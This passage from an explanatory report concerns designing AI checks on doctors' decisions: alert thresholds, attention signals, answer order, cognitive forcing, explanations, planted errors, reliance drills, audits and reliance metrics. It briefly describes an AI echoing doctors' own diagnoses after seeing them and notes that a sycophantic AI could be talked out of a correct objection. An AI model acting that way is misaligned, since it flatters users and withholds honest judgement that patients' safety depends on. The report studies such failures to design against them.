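| Interruptions | 217 | 119 | 55% |
| Quiet marks | 943 | 61 | 6% |

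Interruptions fall by 81%, and more than half of those that remain are correct. But a third of the correct flags become quiet marks, and only about one quiet mark in 15 is correct. A busy doctor will probably stop opening the quiet marks, which would have the same effect as raising the threshold. The hospital could pay a pharmacist to review them instead.

Which flags interrupt should depend on how serious the possible error is, as well as how likely it is. A 5% chance of a fatal overdose deserves an interruption more than a 60% chance that a diagnosis is missing from the record. Someone also has to verify that an alert's grade is a useful sign of errors. At Penda, this was true of red alerts about treatment but not of red alerts about tests.

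### Pointing to a problem without giving the answer

Designers also have to decide whether a flag should recommend a change or only point to the problem. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues call these action signals and attention signals. They had about 300 chess players, 36 of them with master titles, play full games in which an AI sometimes helped at critical moments. It either showed the player the best move or only marked the moment as critical. In other games the players had no help.

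Players who were shown the best move did better on that move, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. Players who were told only that the moment was critical slowed down and played better both then and afterwards. For experts, these attention signals gave more than 70% of the benefit of showing the best move. Weaker players gained less from attention signals.

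An AI check for experienced doctors might therefore work better if it identified the problem and left the solution to them. This should reduce automation bias and keep their skills up. But the chess players got their signals before they moved, from an AI that was almost always right, so the experiment can't show how people handle a mistaken objection to a decision they have already made. Attention signals also take time to act on. A recommended action may be safer in an emergency or with a trainee.

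### Deciding before seeing the AI's view

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer should also reduce automation bias, but it can make people stubborn. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

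*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports a newer, more encouraging experiment in which physicians thought aloud as they diagnosed cases. They were most accurate when the AI's advice came after their first diagnosis, less accurate when it came with the clinical information, and least accurate without any advice. Those who diagnosed first studied the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling good advice from bad.

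In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors difficult written cases, showing some an AI's opinion before they answered and others after. Neither order had a clear advantage. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who answered first scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, although doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

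Answering first may have made the AI less useful, because these doctors pasted in their answers along with the case. Although the researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen them.

The AI should therefore also commit to an answer before seeing the human's. For example, a hospital's software can send it the case without the doctor's decision, save its assessment, and only then compare the two. This protects against sycophancy as well as automation bias. However, several treatments are often acceptable, so the AI may prefer one and the doctor another, and flagging every difference would cause many false alarms. The software should raise a flag only if the doctor's choice looks unsafe.

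### Making people stop and think

Designers can also make people think before they accept or reject a flag. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that it reduced over-reliance on an AI more than explanations did, but people tended to dislike the versions that worked best.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question on 214 people reviewing an AI's plans for writing tasks. One was about what the plan assumed, and the other was about how the result would change if a step were different. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to people's mental effort. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so users' preferences may be a poor guide to which one to use. Using both questions seemed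 no better than using one, and perhaps worse.

Forcing people to think doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three methods of forcing participants to think all failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

An AI check that requires a reason only for overrides makes accepting a flag the easier choice, which encourages automation bias. Asking the same question either way avoids this but takes more time, so it is practical mainly when flags are few. If each answer takes 20 seconds, the doctor with 1,160 flags a year spends almost six and a half hours answering. With only 217 interruptions, the total is about 72 minutes.

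### Reasons that people can check

Explaining each flag may help people reject mistaken ones, but it can also make wrong flags more convincing. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that an AI's wrong suggestions misled both tutors and lay people, whether the AI gave a label alone, written reasoning or highlighted text. When it gave only a label, tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions the AI got wrong, and lay people were wrong on about 76%.

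An explanation can also raise or lower people's trust without improving their judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. The way the advice was presented changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect. A design that raises acceptance would help the stubborn specialists in some of the earlier experiments but harm a doctor who already defers too much.

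A mathematical model by Li, Li and colleagues (2024) suggests why persuasive flags aren't necessarily good ones. A person and an AI can disagree because the person missed something or because they interpret the same facts differently. In the model, the AI persuades people more easily in the first case. Hiding its reasons can make it even more persuasive, because people then can't tell which kind of disagreement they are facing.

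The most useful explanation is probably a fact the doctor can check in seconds. If a drug raises potassium, for example, the flag could show the patient's last potassium result and its date. A doctor who sees that the result is a year old has a good reason to reject the flag. This fits the Google DeepMind finding that evidence alone didn't make raters over-reliant.

Another option is to let the doctor question the AI. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which such conversations helped people use advice better than fixed explanations did, but also research in which they made people rely too much on an AI that was wrong. The doctor could also talk a sycophantic AI out of a correct objection.

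### Planted errors

Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people could tell rare targets from other objects about as well as common ones, but wanted more evidence before reporting them. This increase in caution was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. A green tick after nearly every decision might have a similar effect on doctors.

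Many airports respond with threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a gun, bomb or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener gets feedback afterwards, and the airport records how many of these false threats each screener catches. Under European Union rules, screeners who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the false threats. But they rated 34% of the images as unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. If they caught all the unrealistic ones, they caught only about 82% of the rest.

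Planted targets can improve vigilance as well as measure it, but perhaps only for the kinds of target that people plant. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, planted letters raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, only one of the two target letters was ever planted, and students got no better at finding the other. Similarly, if a hospital planted only dosing errors, doctors might get no better at noticing dangerous drug combinations. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve detection compared with having two people screen each case.

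Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a similar test for people who work with AI. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes the AI give bad advice and checks whether anyone follows it, much as companies send staff fake phishing emails. In their example, an AI that drafts emails to patients inserts a small medical mistake into one email in every 1,000, and the system stops the doctor from sending that email. Hunter and colleagues recommend letting doctors suspend drills in emergencies and explaining each drill afterwards, so that people don't become too sceptical of the AI. They would never run live drills in nuclear command. They haven't yet tested the idea, but they suggest a trial with about 150 or more medical students.

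An AI check needs different drills for different failures. In a hospital, for example, wrongly flagging a doctor's correct decision tests for automation bias, and correctly flagging a known error tests for alert fatigue. To test for complacency, the hospital can give the doctor an old case that is easy to get wrong, keep the AI silent, and see whether the doctor gets it right. Drills that use old scans or invented patients put nobody at risk.

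Drills can also damage the check. Planting 30 false flags a year among the better AI's 278 would lower the share of flags that are correct from 65% to 58%. The original AI already raises 980 false alarms a year, so the hospital could study those instead.

### How many planted errors a hospital needs

Suppose a careful doctor catches 90% of planted errors, and the hospital wants to know if that rate falls to 70%. It sets a number of misses that triggers a warning. The table, calculated with the binomial formula, shows how well this works.

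| Planted errors | Misses that trigger a warning | Chance of warning a doctor still at 90% | Chance of warning a doctor at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 or more | 1% | 35% |
| 25 | 6 or more | 3% | 81% |
| 50 | 10 or more | 2% | 96% |

The hospital would usually miss the decline with ten planted errors, but would detect it about four times in five with 25. If it doesn't already know that the normal rate is 90%, it needs roughly 50 planted errors before the suspected decline and another 50 after it.

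If the hospital plants one error in every 1,000 prescriptions, a doctor who writes 10,000 a year will see only 10 planted errors in that time and would need two and a half years to see 25. But 44 such doctors would together see 25 in about three weeks, so the hospital could notice a general decline long before it could identify which doctors had become less careful. It could still overlook a serious problem in a small group. If five of the 44 fell from catching 90% of planted errors to catching 70%, and the rest stayed at 90%, the average would drop only to about 88%.

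Planting one error in every 200 prescriptions would give each doctor 25 test cases in six months. Even with that many, the rule would produce false warnings for one or two of the 44 doctors each time if none of them had changed. A warning should therefore lead first to more test cases rather than punishment.

### Periods without the AI

Switching the check off for a while shows how well people work without it and gives them practice. The AI can keep running in shadow mode, with its output hidden, as it did for some of Penda's clinicians. Performance without the check also provides the baseline that Wiczorek and Meyer use to measure reliance.

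The drawback is that more errors reach patients. A doctor who writes 10,000 prescriptions a year and gets 2% of them wrong makes about four errors a week. If the AI catches 90% of these and the doctor accepts 80% of its correct flags, a week without the check lets through nearly three extra errors. The hospital could reduce the harm by keeping flags for the most dangerous errors. It could also show the rest at the end of the day, when the doctor could still correct many of the prescriptions.

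There is little evidence that breaks from AI preserve skill. Doctors at the Polish colonoscopy centres seemed to lose skill even though they still did some examinations without AI. Brief breaks may not restore old habits, or doctors may need someone to tell them what they missed.

### Auditing the silent cases

Hospitals can find errors that both the doctor and the AI missed by having someone review decisions the AI didn't flag. Reviewing a random sample of these takes a lot of work. In the original example, 20 of 8,840 unflagged prescriptions are wrong, so a reviewer would have to read about 440 to find one error. At five minutes each, that would take about 37 hours.

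If the AI grades its flags, the quiet marks are a much better place to look, because a reviewer would find an error among them about every 80 minutes. But the AI marks only cases it rates as at least slightly suspicious, so the audit also needs some random cases to find errors that the AI rates as completely ordinary. Reviewers should judge each case without seeing the doctor's decision, or they may simply agree with it.

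### Removing flags that people ignore

The safest flags to remove are probably repeats that the doctor has already rejected for the same patient with a good reason. Ancker and colleagues linked repeated flags to alert fatigue. The software should show the flag again if the patient's condition changes, because the doctor's reason may no longer apply.

Limiting the total number of flags is riskier, because a hospital could lose a whole category of useful warnings without anyone deciding to remove it. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated alarms for nine symptoms in people receiving cancer treatment. With an alarm rate of 10% for each symptom, at least one alarm preceded 35.7% of treatments. The researchers then limited the overall rate to 10% by using the same risk threshold for every symptom. The share of alarms that were correct rose for seven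 symptoms, but the system no longer produced any alarms for nausea or anxiety. Before the limit, 28.5% of nausea alarms had been correct, about three times the underlying rate of 9.2%.

### Measuring true and false flags separately

A hospital that judges its doctors by the share of flags they accept will give a perfect score to any doctor who accepts every flag without reading it. The table compares three doctors using the better AI, which raises 180 true flags and 98 false alarms a year.

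| Doctor | All flags accepted | True flags accepted | False alarms accepted | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 118 |
| Accepts at random | 69% | 69% | 69% | 144 |
| Discerning | 69% | 90% | 30% | 67 |

A better measure is the share of true flags a doctor accepts minus the share of false alarms they accept. This gap is 60 percentage points for the discerning doctor and zero for the other two. The measure matches how *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance, as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. To calculate the gap, the hospital needs reviewers to judge whether a sample of flags was correct without knowing how the doctor responded.

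Even this measure can't detect complacency. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first answer already matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. When the AI is used as a check, this applies to every case it doesn't flag. To find out whether doctors have become less careful, the hospital needs to plant errors, run audits or have doctors work without the AI for a time.

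### Remedies that conflict

A hospital that cuts flags to reduce alert fatigue may need to plant errors so that the gaps between flags don't grow too long. Flagging these known errors correctly would avoid adding false alarms. Having doctors decide before they see the AI's advice suits those who defer to it too much better than those who rarely change their minds.

Personal scores like Penda's can undermine forced reflection by rewarding doctors who simply accept each flag. Doctors may also resist drills and audits if a patient's lawyer could obtain the results.

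Few of these remedies have been tested for long. The experiments on cognitive forcing and on when to show the AI's advice mostly lasted a single session. Penda's graded flags ran for 11 weeks in the first study and about three months in the second, but neither study compared them with ungraded flags. The colonoscopy studies followed doctors for months or years but didn't test whether planned breaks preserve skill. By 2018, Google had been switching off unpopular code checks for years, but its record doesn't show how many useful warnings it lost.

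Threat image projection has probably been in routine use the longest. It gives airports a continuous record of how many planted threats their screeners catch. But where every screener sees planted threats, there is no comparison group, so airports can't tell from the record how vigilant screeners would be without them.
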